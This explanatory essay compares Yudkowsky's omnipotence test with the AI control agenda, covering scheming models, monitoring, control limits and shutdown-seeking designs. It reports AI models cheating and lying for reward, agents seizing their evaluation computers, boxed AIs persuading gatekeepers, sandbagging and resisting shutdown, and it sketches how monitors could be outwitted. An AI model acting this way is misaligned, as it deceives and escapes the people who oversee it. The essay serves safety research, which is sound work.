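# AI control and the omnipotence test: can safety rest on an AI being too weak to do harm?

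## What are the omnipotence test and AI control, and where do they conflict?

The omnipotence test is a design standard for advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that an AI should stay harmless, or fail safely, even if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. AI control is a newer idea, which the nonprofit Redwood Research named in 2023. Its proponents assume that a model may be hostile, put it to work anyway, and try to make sure it cannot overcome the safety measures around it.

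A model that is safe only because it is too weak to get past safety measures fails the omnipotence test, since unlimited power would let it get past any of them. Such a model is therefore safe enough to run by the standard of AI control but not by that of the omnipotence test. This conflict matters in practice because AI companies already use AI agents (models that act on their own as well as answer questions) in their research.

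### What a model wants and what it can do

Developers shape a modern AI model's aims indirectly. They train it on a huge body of text, then adjust it by encouraging the outputs they judge good and discouraging the rest. Experts cannot fully interpret the resulting patterns. According to CSET's *AI Control* (2025), an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, this leaves them unsure whether the adjustment removed a dangerous tendency or only made it show up less often. A model is misaligned if its aims lead it to try to do harm. "Aims" and "wants" are shorthand for the outcomes its behaviour steers towards, and the argument does not depend on whether a model has feelings.

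Milder misalignment is already familiar. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the standard method for training models on human feedback, gave a series of public lectures in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that present training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. His main example is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. He says the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

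An AI's abilities are separate from its goals. An aligned AI can try to do what its user wants but be too stupid to manage it, as a journalist notes in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026). Similarly, a hostile AI can be too weak to do much damage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between shaping what an AI wants, which he called "motivation selection", and restricting what it can do, which he called "capability control". Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI* (2026) credits the book as the origin of the present split between the two approaches.

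### Scheming and untrusted models

Much of the dispute exists because developers cannot observe a model's motives, and the most important reason they cannot is scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word for an AI that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model understands how its developers are training it and gives them the behaviour they reward. It also behaves well on any test meant to expose its motives, so a good result is weak evidence that its motives are good.

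Carlsmith worries that behaving well in training may help a model gain power, whatever it wants the power for. A very wide range of goals would then lead to the same good behaviour. He also sees grounds for comfort. A schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to behave and when to defect, which may hurt its performance, and training tends to remove whatever hurts performance. He roughly estimated a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, if developers trained it with the ordinary methods of the time and it understood its own situation. He expected the risk to rise with more powerful models, which have better prospects of escaping or taking over. He also warned that models that are not schemers can do some of the same things, such as seizing control of their surroundings to secure a reward.

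Proponents of control start from that uncertainty. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (Redwood Research, 2024) calls a model "untrusted" if it might be scheming, which includes any model capable enough to be dangerous whose aims nobody has shown to be safe. Short of a scientific breakthrough, the only way Redwood Research knew to rule out scheming with confidence was to show that a model is not capable enough to scheme. In early 2024 it judged that GPT-4 was not. Older and weaker models of this sort are "trusted", meaning that they make mistakes but researchers have good reason to think they are not scheming. The most useful models will therefore nearly always be untrusted.

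### The omnipotence test

*Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an entry in the online reference work Arbital, requires that an advanced AI stay aligned, fail safely or at least cause no catastrophe, "even if it suddenly knows all facts and can directly ordain any possible outcome". If designers can predict that an agent might act destructively with unlimited power, they should treat this as a bug in the design, even if the agent will never have such power. Nobody can run the test on a real machine, so designers can only apply it to their own plans, by asking whether any step relies on the AI not knowing something or not being able to do something.

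In one of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. This plan fails the test because it assumes that no gain will come faster than a person can react. In a design that passes, the AI itself would detect any new capability that nobody has vetted, and stop until a programmer approves its use. As the example suggests, an AI with quite limited values could pass if it reliably halts whenever something strange happens.

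Yudkowsky also thinks the design has already gone wrong if the AI searches for a way to do harm or get around a security measure, even when everyone expects the search to find nothing. The omnipotence test is one application of a broader rule from Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, that people should never build a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it.

The omnipotence test doesn't forbid external barriers. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts safety measures by how each would deal with an AI that unexpectedly gets an internet connection. A well-directed AI uses the connection for good, because it wants to and understands how. A limited AI leaves it alone, because nobody has cleared it to act there. Opposition means cutting the cable and shielding the machine, in the hope that an AI that wants to get online will be unable to. Yudkowsky approves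 of opposition as a fallback, added after the designers have made the AI safe on the assumption that every such barrier will fail. AI control is opposition in this sense, but its proponents are prepared to rely on it.

### AI control

Redwood Research describes two defences against scheming models. Alignment means making sure that models are not scheming, and control means making sure that people are safe even if the models are scheming, because they "are not capable of subverting your safety measures". CSET makes the same distinction when it says that alignment is meant to stop an AI from attempting harm, and control to stop the attempt from succeeding.

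A set of safety measures has the control property if a model that might be scheming could not find and carry out any strategy with more than a small probability of causing an unacceptable outcome, such as copying itself out of the AI company's computers. Redwood Research compares this to a careful company that cannot be certain none of its employees work for a rival, and so arranges its affairs to survive a few who do.

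Monitoring means that people or other AI systems watch what an untrusted model does so that they can stop a harmful act before it takes effect. Auditing means reviewing the model's past work, or something suspicious, for evidence of sabotage. Both aim to keep a scheming AI from causing a catastrophe before someone catches it, which is a narrower goal than perfect behaviour. Redwood Research counts catching a model in the act as a success because it thinks proof of serious misalignment would make a company much more likely to shut the model down.

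Redwood Research, a proponent of AI control, acknowledges that the approach "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". As the capability gap widens between the strongest models and the people and trusted models overseeing them, the safety measures will at some point stop working, and evaluators will also become unable to check reliably whether they work. The control limit of a set of measures is the level of capability above which they can no longer restrain a hostile model. Control is meant for early transformative AI, the first systems that can greatly speed up research. These would be roughly at human level and well short of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

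### The conflict in one formula

A simple product shows how the two ideas fit together and where they part:

risk = P(the model tries to cause disaster) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

Alignment lowers the chance that an AI will try to cause a disaster, while control lowers the chance that it will succeed if it tries. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 0.3 chance of trying and, with safety measures in place, a 0.1 chance of succeeding if it does. The risk is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. The omnipotence test sets the chance of success to 1, because an all-powerful AI succeeds at whatever it tries, so the risk becomes 30%. In this example, control makes the model ten times safer, but by Yudkowsky's standard it does nothing to repair the design.

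The illustrative 0.1 is close to what proponents expect. Redwood Research estimated that if an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1%, the true chance would be more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation might be faulty. Multiplying that by a 0.3 chance of an attempt gives an overall risk of 1.5% to 6%. Carlsmith's 25% is harder to use in this calculation because it is the chance that a model is scheming, and a scheming model may never act if it never sees a good opportunity.

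An AI's chance of beating the safety measures also rises as models improve. If the measures stay the same and a more capable successor has a 50% chance of beating them, the risk rises from 3% to 15%. If that chance is 90%, the risk is 27%, and control barely reduces it. Better measures can lower the risk again for a while, but how long they can keep doing so is disputed, and the time may be short. Christiano sees a risk that, as early as 2027, large numbers of AI models acting together outside human control could bring down a government.

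The formula can understate the risk under the omnipotence test because it treats the chance of an attempt as fixed. A schemer that can calculate will hold back when it expects to lose. A model with a 0.3 chance of making an attempt inside a well-guarded company might be much more likely to make one if it were all-powerful, so the true figure under the omnipotence test could be well above 30%. The word "tries" also has to cover an AI that does damage in pursuit of some other goal, with no wish to hurt anyone, because Yudkowsky's question is whether the running program would lead to bad outcomes.

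Neither side objects to using both kinds of protection. Yudkowsky would keep the barriers as a backup, and Redwood Research wants companies to invest in alignment too, since a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both protections fail. They disagree about whether anyone should knowingly run a model when the chance that it will attempt harm is still high and people's safety depends on its low chance of success.

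### Bridge or trap

Those who answer yes see control as a temporary measure, to be used until something that does not depend on the AI's weakness can replace it. Redwood Research takes this position, including its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, and its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They are betting that controlled models can do much of the work needed to make later ones safe. Carlsmith (2025) takes a similar view in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. He finds restrictions on what AIs can do most promising for earlier systems that are not yet superintelligent, and thinks that anyone building full superintelligence will probably also need a mature science of shaping motives. Greenblatt supports control, but in a written debate, *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2024), he guesses that it would be better to restrict the scaling-up of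 AI at once, if that were feasible.

Others suspect that control may keep a dangerous course looking safe until models become too capable to control, with no replacement ready. Oliver Habryka, the sceptic in that debate, expects control to fail by default as models become more competent, and fears that companies will mainly use controlled models to build stronger ones. The researcher John Wentworth argues against the whole programme in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). Yudkowsky and MIRI oppose continuing on this course at all. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, human extinction is the default outcome unless governments step in to halt development.

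The two camps are closer than those verdicts suggest. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, is "quite sympathetic" to that claim when it is limited to superintelligence built with methods like today's. He disagrees with them about the period before superintelligence. He expects that researchers will have had powerful AI for a while by then and will have much more practice with models that misbehave, and he thinks this gives people many chances to reduce the risk. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as confident that it will not change the result.

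Some people outside both camps do not accept that control has to be temporary. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) expresses cautious optimism that control can keep pace with rising capability if companies and governments invest enough in it.

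## Why should an AI's safety not depend on its weakness?

Anyone who hopes that control will keep pace with capability is relying on a forecast of what future AIs will be unable to do. Yudkowsky's first reason for the omnipotence test is that he distrusts such forecasts. He also argues that a design that becomes dangerous with unlimited power already has something wrong with it, and that nobody should run a program that looks for ways to hurt people, however unlikely it is to find one. Both arguments would apply even if the forecasts were good.

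### Guesses that carry the weight

Suppose a developer believes that a model cannot work out a certain fact, or cannot reach computers outside the company. If the model would do serious damage once it could, then everybody's safety rests on that belief. Yudkowsky calls such guesses "load-bearing" and wants designers to stop relying on them. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Some designs are safe only as long as the AI lacks certain knowledge or certain options.
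2. Nobody can be extremely confident about the most an advanced AI will know or be able to do, or about how fast it could gain an ability.
3. So nobody can be extremely confident that such a design is safe.
4. A mistake could be catastrophic, so designers need that confidence.
5. They could instead build an AI that would stay harmless, or stop, whatever it came to know or be able to do.
6. They should therefore build that one.

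Step 2 has good support. People can guard only against strategies they have thought of, and, as Arbital points out, any escape route that a person writes down is one that people can think of. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI research agenda (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), gives the example of a program that learns to play a video game with the score as its reward. A weak learner earns points by playing. A stronger one may find a glitch that yields enormous scores, and stop playing in any sense its programmers care about. The reward is the same and only the ability has changed, so the weak version's good behaviour was a poor guide to the strong one's. The agenda concludes that a solution which depends on a system's ignorance of a discoverable fact, or on its failure to think of a strategy, is "unsatisfactory in the long term". Proponents of control could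 agree, since they claim only that control can work in the short term.

Step 5 is much shakier, because it assumes that somebody knows how to build such an AI.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI design is faulty if the AI would do harm given unlimited power, whether or not it will ever have that power. He imagines NASA engineers discovering that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and blow up a rocket's engines. They would take the problem seriously even if no such alignment were due for a century. Correct code would not blow up the rocket under any arrangement of planets, so the crash means that the code mishandles some general case, which the alignment merely revealed. Likewise, if an AI would use unlimited power to do harm, its aims already differ from its designers' aims, even if it is too weak for the difference to show.

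The analogy is a little weaker than it seems. A pocket calculator gives an error when a number is too long for its display, but nobody distrusts its ordinary sums for that reason. Likewise, a small mistake in an AI's goal may do almost no harm while the AI chooses among a few ordinary plans, and become disastrous when it can pick the most extreme of all possible plans. The NASA story fits a scheming model much better. A schemer is waiting for the very conditions in which it would defect, so its developers cannot treat those conditions as an unlikely accident.

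A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* agrees with some critics that no real machine will be omniscient, but adds that there is still ample room above human ability. An AI could in time match 10 trillion unusually smart people, each working at 100 times human speed, and a plan that fails against omnipotence may well fail against that. Arbital's everyday version of the test is that designers should plan as if the AI will get internet access "on some random Tuesday".

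### Searches for a way to do harm

The objection to harmful programs rests on the non-adversarial principle, which Arbital explains by treating an AI as a search. An AI with the task of putting a strawberry on a plate searches the strategies it can imagine for one that achieves this. If it also starts to search for a way onto the internet, and its operators have cut the connection, they are relying on that search to fail.

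Arbital raises two objections to relying on an AI's weakness for safety. First, if the AI is searching for ways to do harm, its operators have to outthink a search that may be stranger or better than their own thinking. Second, the operators caused that search, because everything that happens inside a computer, including any code the AI writes for itself, follows from code that people chose to run. Arbital compares the arrangement to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

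The worry about a battle of wits repeats the earlier one about forecasts. The complaint about responsibility is different, and it would hold even if the AI's search were certain to fail. By itself, it seems a weak reason to give up a useful system, because a company loses little when a computer wastes some computing time on a hopeless search. It is stronger as a point about evidence. Designers who find their AI looking for a way around a barrier have learned that they were wrong about what it is trying to do, and they should wonder what else they got wrong.

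### Who presses pause

The pause button in Yudkowsky's first example shows how a design can depend on a guess about how fast an AI will gain power. If programmers need an hour to notice a gain, judge it dangerous and press the button, the plan works for a dangerous gain that takes a day but not for one that takes ten minutes. A long record of slow gains makes the ten-minute case look improbable, but Yudkowsky would not let the design depend on that record.

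If an AI suspends itself when it gains new power, nobody has to race to stop it, whether the gain took a day or a second. To suspend itself, the AI does not need to know how to use the new power safely.

This design still relies on guesses that the AI can recognise its own new abilities and will reliably stop when it does. It replaces a guess about the AI's power with one about its aims, and because developers can see so little of a model's motives, the new guess is not obviously safer. A defender of the test could answer that designers have at least some say over an AI's aims, and that a correct guess about them would remain correct as the AI improves.

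Yudkowsky's second example is the choice between a blacklist and a whitelist of plans. A blacklist permits any plan without a listed bad feature, while a whitelist permits only listed plans and cautious generalisations from them. If an AI that orders laboratory supplies under a blacklist of fifty forbidden actions gains an ability that opens up a thousand unforeseen options, the blacklist will permit nearly all of them. A whitelist would block these options until a person approved them.

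Whitelisting limits an AI to approved plans, so it cannot surprise its owners with a better one. Taylor and colleagues count the ability to solve problems in surprising ways among the main attractions of learning systems. It is also hard to define which plans belong on the whitelist. They retell a classic parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that every Soviet tank had been photographed on a sunny day and every American tank on a cloudy one, so the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. A whitelist built on a mislearned concept like that would admit plans that nobody meant to approve.

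### Barriers as the second line of defence

Yudkowsky accepts barriers and monitoring as a fallback, but he wants designers to consider them second. In *Niceness is the first line of defense* (2017), he tells designers to begin by pretending that no barriers exist, so that nothing distracts them from imagining an AI that would not want to hurt anyone however powerful it became. They may assume that the AI has realistic amounts of power and cannot break the laws of physics only afterwards, when they add barriers. He calls guessing an AI's actual capabilities "a reasonable project", as long as it serves these fallbacks.

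Arbital compares the principle to the design of a nuclear power plant. Engineers put a concrete shell around the reactor in case the core melts down, but they would not let it melt down just because they expect the shell to hold. If an AI did try to escape, developers who followed the principle would be very surprised and would look for the assumption that had failed. Redwood Research, which allows for such attempts from the start, would count catching one as a success. The two groups might build identical barriers, but the developers who followed the principle would never have run the model if they had thought the barriers were necessary.

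### When one part outgrows another

In the comments below the Arbital entry, a sceptic asked whether the test requires a system with many parts, or a world with many AI systems, to stay safe if one part or system becomes omniscient and the others do not. He thought this would be nice to have but very ambitious, and possibly unimportant. He expected any huge gap in power to be obvious to the AIs that design new AIs. Someone might object that if a large enough gap would break the system, there is little reason to trust that the real gap is small, but he did not find this compelling in cases where designers can say fairly precisely how small the gap must be.

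Another commenter calls the sceptic Paul, almost certainly Paul Christiano, who was arguing with Yudkowsky on the same site in that period. In a December 2015 thread, Christiano (2015) teased Arbital's readers for being 99% sure of another claim on the site, and Yudkowsky called him "Paul" in his reply.

The reply below the omnipotence test, apparently by Yudkowsky, was an emphatic yes. He argued that if a system becomes unsafe when part A gets too much smarter than part B, its designers should have made it notice the gap and then limit A or shut down. He asked what mechanism would otherwise keep the system safe. A third participant pointed out that Paul had said the situation was unlikely, not that it was safe.

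The exchange matters for control because developers who use weaker trusted models to watch a stronger untrusted one depend on such a gap staying small. *Robustness to scale* (Scott Garrabrant, 2018) later named the problem "robustness to relative scale". In its example, one part of a system suggests plans and another looks for faults in them. If the suggester improves faster than the checker, it may produce plans that exploit the checker's blind spots. MIRI describes a similar danger inside a single agent. If the part that pursues goals becomes too capable relative to the part that keeps track of the facts, it may try to fool that part.

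How worrying this is depends on how well people can measure the gap. One commenter on Garrabrant's post was fairly relaxed, because his own scheme assumed only that one more small step of training doesn't make a model much better. Another replied that this assumption may not be enough when the two sides have different jobs, since the same training could improve one side faster than the other. This objection applies to control, because attacking and checking are different jobs.

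### Bostrom and the confined oracle

The idea that an AI's aims matter more than the restraints on it is older than the omnipotence test. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats limits on capability as temporary and auxiliary, because people cannot keep a superintelligence confined forever and will eventually have to give it values they can live with. Giving it those values is hard, since nobody can write down every possible world and assign each one a score. According to a commentary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom wanted protection of either kind in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because it could then have a decisive advantage over people.

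Bostrom was less of a purist than Yudkowsky. According to *Superintelligence 14*, part of a reading-group guide to his book, he thought it useful to ask which set of methods best suits the situation, rather than which single method is best. On that view, relying heavily on restraints could be right for one generation of AI and wrong for the next.

Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong had already examined the strictest form of restraint in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which considers an AI shut in a box and able only to answer questions. Armstrong always recommended physical confinement but judged it insufficient on its own, because an oracle that can talk to people can persuade them. Yudkowsky had played the boxed AI in role-played trials and persuaded three of five gatekeepers to let him out. An oracle might also become so important to the economy that nobody would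 dare to turn it off.

Armstrong still thought oracles worth pursuing, because a safe oracle is a far simpler target than a safe AI that acts in the world. Libertarians and communists would want very different things from an AI that acts in the world, but they could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. He also thought that some checks would become less useful as the AI improved. For example, tempting an AI with forbidden things is a good test early in its development, but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap. He expected more from research on motives than from research on confinement, since people already had a good idea of how to confine things. Redwood Research's programme is partly a bet that he was wrong about which research would help more, at least for AIs near human level.

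### A standard that nobody can yet meet

Arbital concedes that implementing the non-adversarial principle is "a major open problem", and its off-switch example shows why. An AI that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. If its designers make it want the switch to exist, it still wants nobody to press it. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people want to press it, it has a reason to influence what people want. If they make it want to shut down after a press, it may first build a second AI to finish the errand. They could try to build an AI that never thinks about the switch, but the switch is part of the world, and an AI that is good at explaining the world will tend to discover it.

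The test is useful for finding hidden assumptions, even if no available design passes it. Garrabrant defends a softer standard on similar grounds. He becomes very worried when a proposal would not survive a large rise in capability, but he accepts that people may have to depend on such systems and be careful not to push them too far. He asks only that they realise they are doing so. One reader of his post reasonably worried that even this standard might lead someone to scrap a bright but flawed idea that others could have repaired.

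Some researchers hope to get closer to the full standard. *A list of core AI safety problems* notes that testing covers only some of the situations an AI could meet. Ruling out failures in the rest requires an argument that holds for every case, which mathematicians can sometimes provide. Nobody will know enough about the real world to prove that an AI can never cause a catastrophe by unlucky coincidence, so the realistic goal is to guarantee that the probability stays below some limit. Such a guarantee would still be far stronger than a developer's guess about what a model cannot do.

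The test is much more controversial as a condition for running an AI at all. Yudkowsky asks a designer whose program fails the test why they don't write different code instead. That question made sense for a machine whose programmers specify what it searches for. But developers train today's models instead of writing their behaviour, and they cannot reliably train out a tendency to scheme, so nobody knows how to write the different code. Developers must therefore choose between running a model that fails the test and not building it, and MIRI now argues for not building it. Step 5 of the argument, which promised designers a better alternative, no longer applies, and the case has to rest on how bad the risk is compared with what would be lost by waiting.

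### An AI that wants to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. The AI would work on its assigned tasks only because it cannot yet reach the switch. If it became powerful enough to do so, it is meant to shut itself down. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure reaches a certain level. The proposal builds on earlier work by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others.

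The design uses an inner and an outer barrier. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can get through it and reach the off-switch just beyond. The outer one is as strong as possible. For example, if the developers worry about an AI gaining free access to the internet, they can set up a web page that shuts the AI down at the first visit, and tell the AI about it. Because the AI's goal is to shut down, it would visit the page as soon as it gained internet access, and it would have no reason to evade this tripwire.

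Conitzer sketches a proof that a developer who works this way will never create a dangerous AI. He describes abilities with lists of numbers, but a single scale conveys the idea. Say that AIs become dangerous at 100 and can get through the inner barrier from 80 upwards. The proof needs four assumptions:

- Every dangerous ability has a lower level, here 80, that is enough to pass the inner barrier.
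- The developers try out an AI somewhere between the two levels, say at 90, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
- That AI does go straight to the switch.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four conditions hold, nobody reaches 100, because the AI at 90 will have shut itself down and ended the programme. The proof fails if the developers jump from 75 to 105.

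He calls these assumptions "rather strong" and explains how each could fail. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability when they design the inner barrier. Training may produce an AI that appears to have the right goal in tests but abandons it in other conditions. An AI trained to complete every objective it receives might delay shutting itself down until it had finished its other work. Perhaps most plausibly, a company whose AI keeps turning itself off may strengthen the inner barrier and try again. Even if the design works, society could be harmed if it comes to depend on an AI that one day finds a way to shut itself down.

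The valve only partly passes the omnipotence test. An AI with unlimited power whose overriding wish was to be off, quickly and with no side effects, would switch itself off. But the wish has to be exactly right, because an AI that only wants to be off might blow up the world to make sure of it. An AI that cannot yet reach the switch might also gather power in order to reach it, as Conitzer acknowledges. And the proof assumes that capabilities will not jump sharply from one AI to the next, which is the kind of guess that Yudkowsky did not want safety to rest on.

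### Bridges, boilers and safes

Engineers routinely rely on rated limits, and one could argue that an AI should be put to work within its own. A bridge has a maximum load and a boiler a maximum pressure, and nobody condemns either because an infinite load or pressure would destroy it. The builders estimate the worst they expect, add a generous margin and forbid anything beyond that. A commenter in the discussion *But how likely are we to create a dangerous paperclipper* makes the same point about cars, saying that society sets speed limits instead of struggling to make the fastest possible car safe.

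One reason for caution is that a lorry does not look for the weakest bolt in a bridge. Suppose that each possible route around a set of safety measures has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being open, independently of the others. An accident that tries one route at random gets through 0.1% of the time. An adversary that can check *n* routes before acting finds an open one with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that at least one route gets past the same measures is about 10% for 100 routes, 63% for 1,000, and more than 99% for 5,000. This calculation favors the adversary, since it ignores the chance of being caught during the search, but it shows why measures that leave an ample margin against accidents can leave little against a capable opponent.

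The load on a bridge also stays close to what the engineers predicted, or grows slowly enough for inspectors to notice. If the load doubled every year, a bridge built to carry four times its expected traffic would reach its limit in two years. When a bridge does fail, other bridges survive, and engineers learn from the collapse. But an AI that escapes its limits might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

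AI controls can be adequate without being able to stop an omnipotent AI, just as a safe can be adequate without being unbreakable. Testing laboratories rate some safes by the number of minutes they resist a skilled attacker with specified tools, and such a safe is good enough if guards will arrive in time. The owner does have to know the rating, though, and replace the safe when better tools appear. An AI company, unlike the owner of a safe, builds both the AI and its controls, so it can wait to build a more capable AI until the controls are ready.

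## What does the control agenda bet on, and why?

An AI company that holds back a stronger model until its controls are ready gains little unless the models it can already control are good for something. Redwood Research is betting that they can help make later models safe. Control can serve as a bridge in this way only if four claims are true:

1. Some AIs will be useful enough for this work before they become too capable to control.
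2. Developers can tell roughly where the control limit lies before they cross it.
3. The time between the first useful AIs and the first uncontrollable ones is long enough.
4. Companies will use that time to make later AIs safe.

The alternative to betting on these claims is to stop, but Shlegeris doubts that companies will. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he would be surprised if developers got the probability of scheming below 5% before their models become dangerous. He expected companies to run the models anyway, perhaps because a more careless competitor was close behind. He added that safety researchers used to imagine a world where strict rules or a company's own conscience would prevent this, and that nobody in that world would want to rely on control.

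### Useful before uncontrollable

Suppose that a single scale could measure capability. Let *U* be the lowest level at which an AI can substantially reduce the risk from its successors. Redwood Research thinks this would probably mean speeding up research and development by a large factor, perhaps 30. Let *L* be the control limit. The first claim is then

*U* < *L*

If *U* is 70 and *L* is 90, a company can get valuable work out of models between 70 and 90. If *U* is 70 and *L* is 65, the company cannot control any model capable enough to do the job. It could then look for better safety measures, run a model it cannot control, or stop building.

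Another level on the scale is *D*, the point at which an AI could cause a catastrophe if nobody took any precautions. Without safety measures, the control limit is *D*, and each measure that works raises it. The bet is that measures a company can afford will raise the limit past *U*.

Redwood Research expects useful AIs to be dangerous. To speed up safety research, an AI would need broad knowledge, skill at planning and programming, and an understanding of its own situation. An AI with all of these could probably also survive and gather power on its own. If useful AIs turn out to be harmless, they will not need controlling. Shlegeris thinks nobody should turn on AIs that are dangerous without being very useful.

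In the podcast interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024), Shlegeris gave his simplest reason for expecting *U* to be below *L*. His example is a huge supply of cheap, fast human workers, any of whom might be a traitor. They would be enormously useful but also dangerous, since humans have carried out every takeover in history. Yet he and Greenblatt think it would be very hard for such workers to cause a catastrophe while a careful company watched everything they did. Shlegeris said that this is not a valid argument as it stands, because AIs may differ from people in the ways that matter.

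Some of the differences favour the AIs. In a scenario Shlegeris described to Wiblin, a company in 2028 has about 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest model, each running some 15 times faster than a person. Multiplying the two gives the work of 1.5 million people. Copies of one model are also likely to be either all loyal or all hostile. Shlegeris guesses that fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so Google can usually rely on one employee to check another. An AI company can't assume that one copy of a model will reliably check another. But the company controls almost all the information that reaches its models, whereas human spies can talk to each other after they go home.

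A more serious difficulty is that ability doesn't lie on a single scale. An AI might be no better than a good human researcher at most things but far better than any human at hacking or persuasion. Redwood Research calls a skill "qualitatively wildly superhuman" if a team of people with months to spend could not match it or could not understand how it works. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that human experts had not expected. Greenblatt told Filan that control depends on AIs being unable to do something similar in their work, by taking actions that look fine to people even after long study but have effects that nobody could have predicted.

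Redwood Research thinks early useful AIs will probably not be wildly superhuman at skills that could do harm. An AI that was wildly superhuman at everything would have become useful much earlier, and the most valuable safety work doesn't seem to need superhuman ability. Hacking and persuasion should also improve roughly in step with general ability, as long as developers do not train models much harder on those skills than on others. Filan objected that language models sometimes become good at something unexpectedly, such as writing limericks. Greenblatt said this was among his top five concerns about the approach. Shlegeris answered that only a few abilities would be disastrous if they appeared suddenly, and that each would take a very large jump.

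These arguments date from early 2024, when Redwood Research noted that it had few examples to go on. The remaining step is the belief that models without any wildly superhuman skill could not get around careful control. Greenblatt and Shlegeris found this hard to justify briefly and said that their optimism came mostly from thinking through many different cases, so the inequality rests largely on their judgement.

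### Testing ability instead of motive

To stay below the control limit, a company has to know roughly where the limit is. Proponents think this is feasible because the limit depends on what a model can do, and a model's abilities are easier to test than its motives.

Greenblatt told Filan that nobody knows how AIs represent their intentions internally, or what would change them. Researchers cannot even be sure whether a given change in training, such as better feedback, would make a model more or less likely to act against its developers. Filan suggested that control is about questions like whether somebody can break through a wall, while alignment is about how a neural network encodes desires, and Shlegeris thought this was a good way to put it.

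Shlegeris's other reason is that a schemer would pass any test of its motives. In a test of control, researchers play the attacker. They look for the most damaging thing the model could do under the planned safety measures, train the model to attempt it, and estimate how often it would succeed. They can take their time and learn from failed attempts, while a real schemer might ruin its chances with a single mistake. If the researchers try hard and fail, the model would probably fail too. Redwood Research thinks such a test is about as hard as checking a company's defences against human attackers, which takes a lot of skilled work but no scientific breakthrough.

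The method depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. This can fail because a scheming model has a reason to do badly on purpose, and the attacking team may miss a strategy.

Errors of this kind use up part of the useful range. Suppose that the company's estimate of *L* could be too high by as much as *m*. To be safe it must stop at its estimate minus *m*, so the bet now requires that

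*L* − *U* > *m*

If *U* is 70 and the estimated limit is 90, a possible error of 10 leaves the models between 70 and 80. A possible error of 20 leaves none, even if the true limit is 90 and the first claim was right.

### Where the caution ends

Redwood Research tests safety measures under very pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that every model capable of scheming is always trying to defeat the measures, plans well, coordinates with its copies and knows what the measures are. Shlegeris defends this approach in Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* (2025), although he doubts that most of the risk comes from models that fit the whole description. He argues that each assumption could be true, and that measures that work when all of them hold will also work when some do not. He compares the approach to the cryptographic principle that designers should assume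 the enemy knows their system.

The assumptions also make it harder for a company to fool itself or a regulator. If a developer may argue that its model is probably too disorganised to coordinate with its copies, it can run several weak experiments and report whichever one supports that claim. But the assumptions can be unrealistic. Shlegeris describes a project in which researchers needed heavy computing to work out how often a schemer ought to attack, a calculation that no AI could plausibly do in its head. He writes that this felt silly, but that he knew of no other assumption as principled as supposing that the AI picks the best strategy available.

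This pessimism does not extend to ability. Redwood Research tries to measure how good a model is at carrying out an attack instead of assuming it is arbitrarily good. In its original experiments, some attempts at sabotage got past every safety measure. Redwood counted how often such attempts succeeded and treated that as a cautious estimate of the risk, rather than concluding that the measures were worthless.

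Control reverses the omnipotence test. In the formula for risk, it sets the chance of an attempt to 1 and relies on a low chance of success. For the model with a 0.3 chance of trying and a measured 0.1 chance of succeeding, this raises the estimated risk from 3% to 10%, which looks cautious. But if the measurement was badly wrong and the real chance of success is 0.9, the true risk is 27%, so the estimate was far too low even though it assumed the worst about motive.

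Shlegeris argues that any plan has to stop being cautious somewhere, because otherwise there is nothing left to plan. He accepts that control is less cautious than never building or running a very capable model that might be dangerously misaligned, but he prefers it because he thinks it is much more achievable in the political situation he expects. He has become less hopeful even about control in its strict form. In the same essay, he estimated a more than 50% chance that, if AI surpasses human abilities within five years, no leading company will follow a plan that clearly keeps the risk of catastrophe below 1% a year.

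### Time and vigilance

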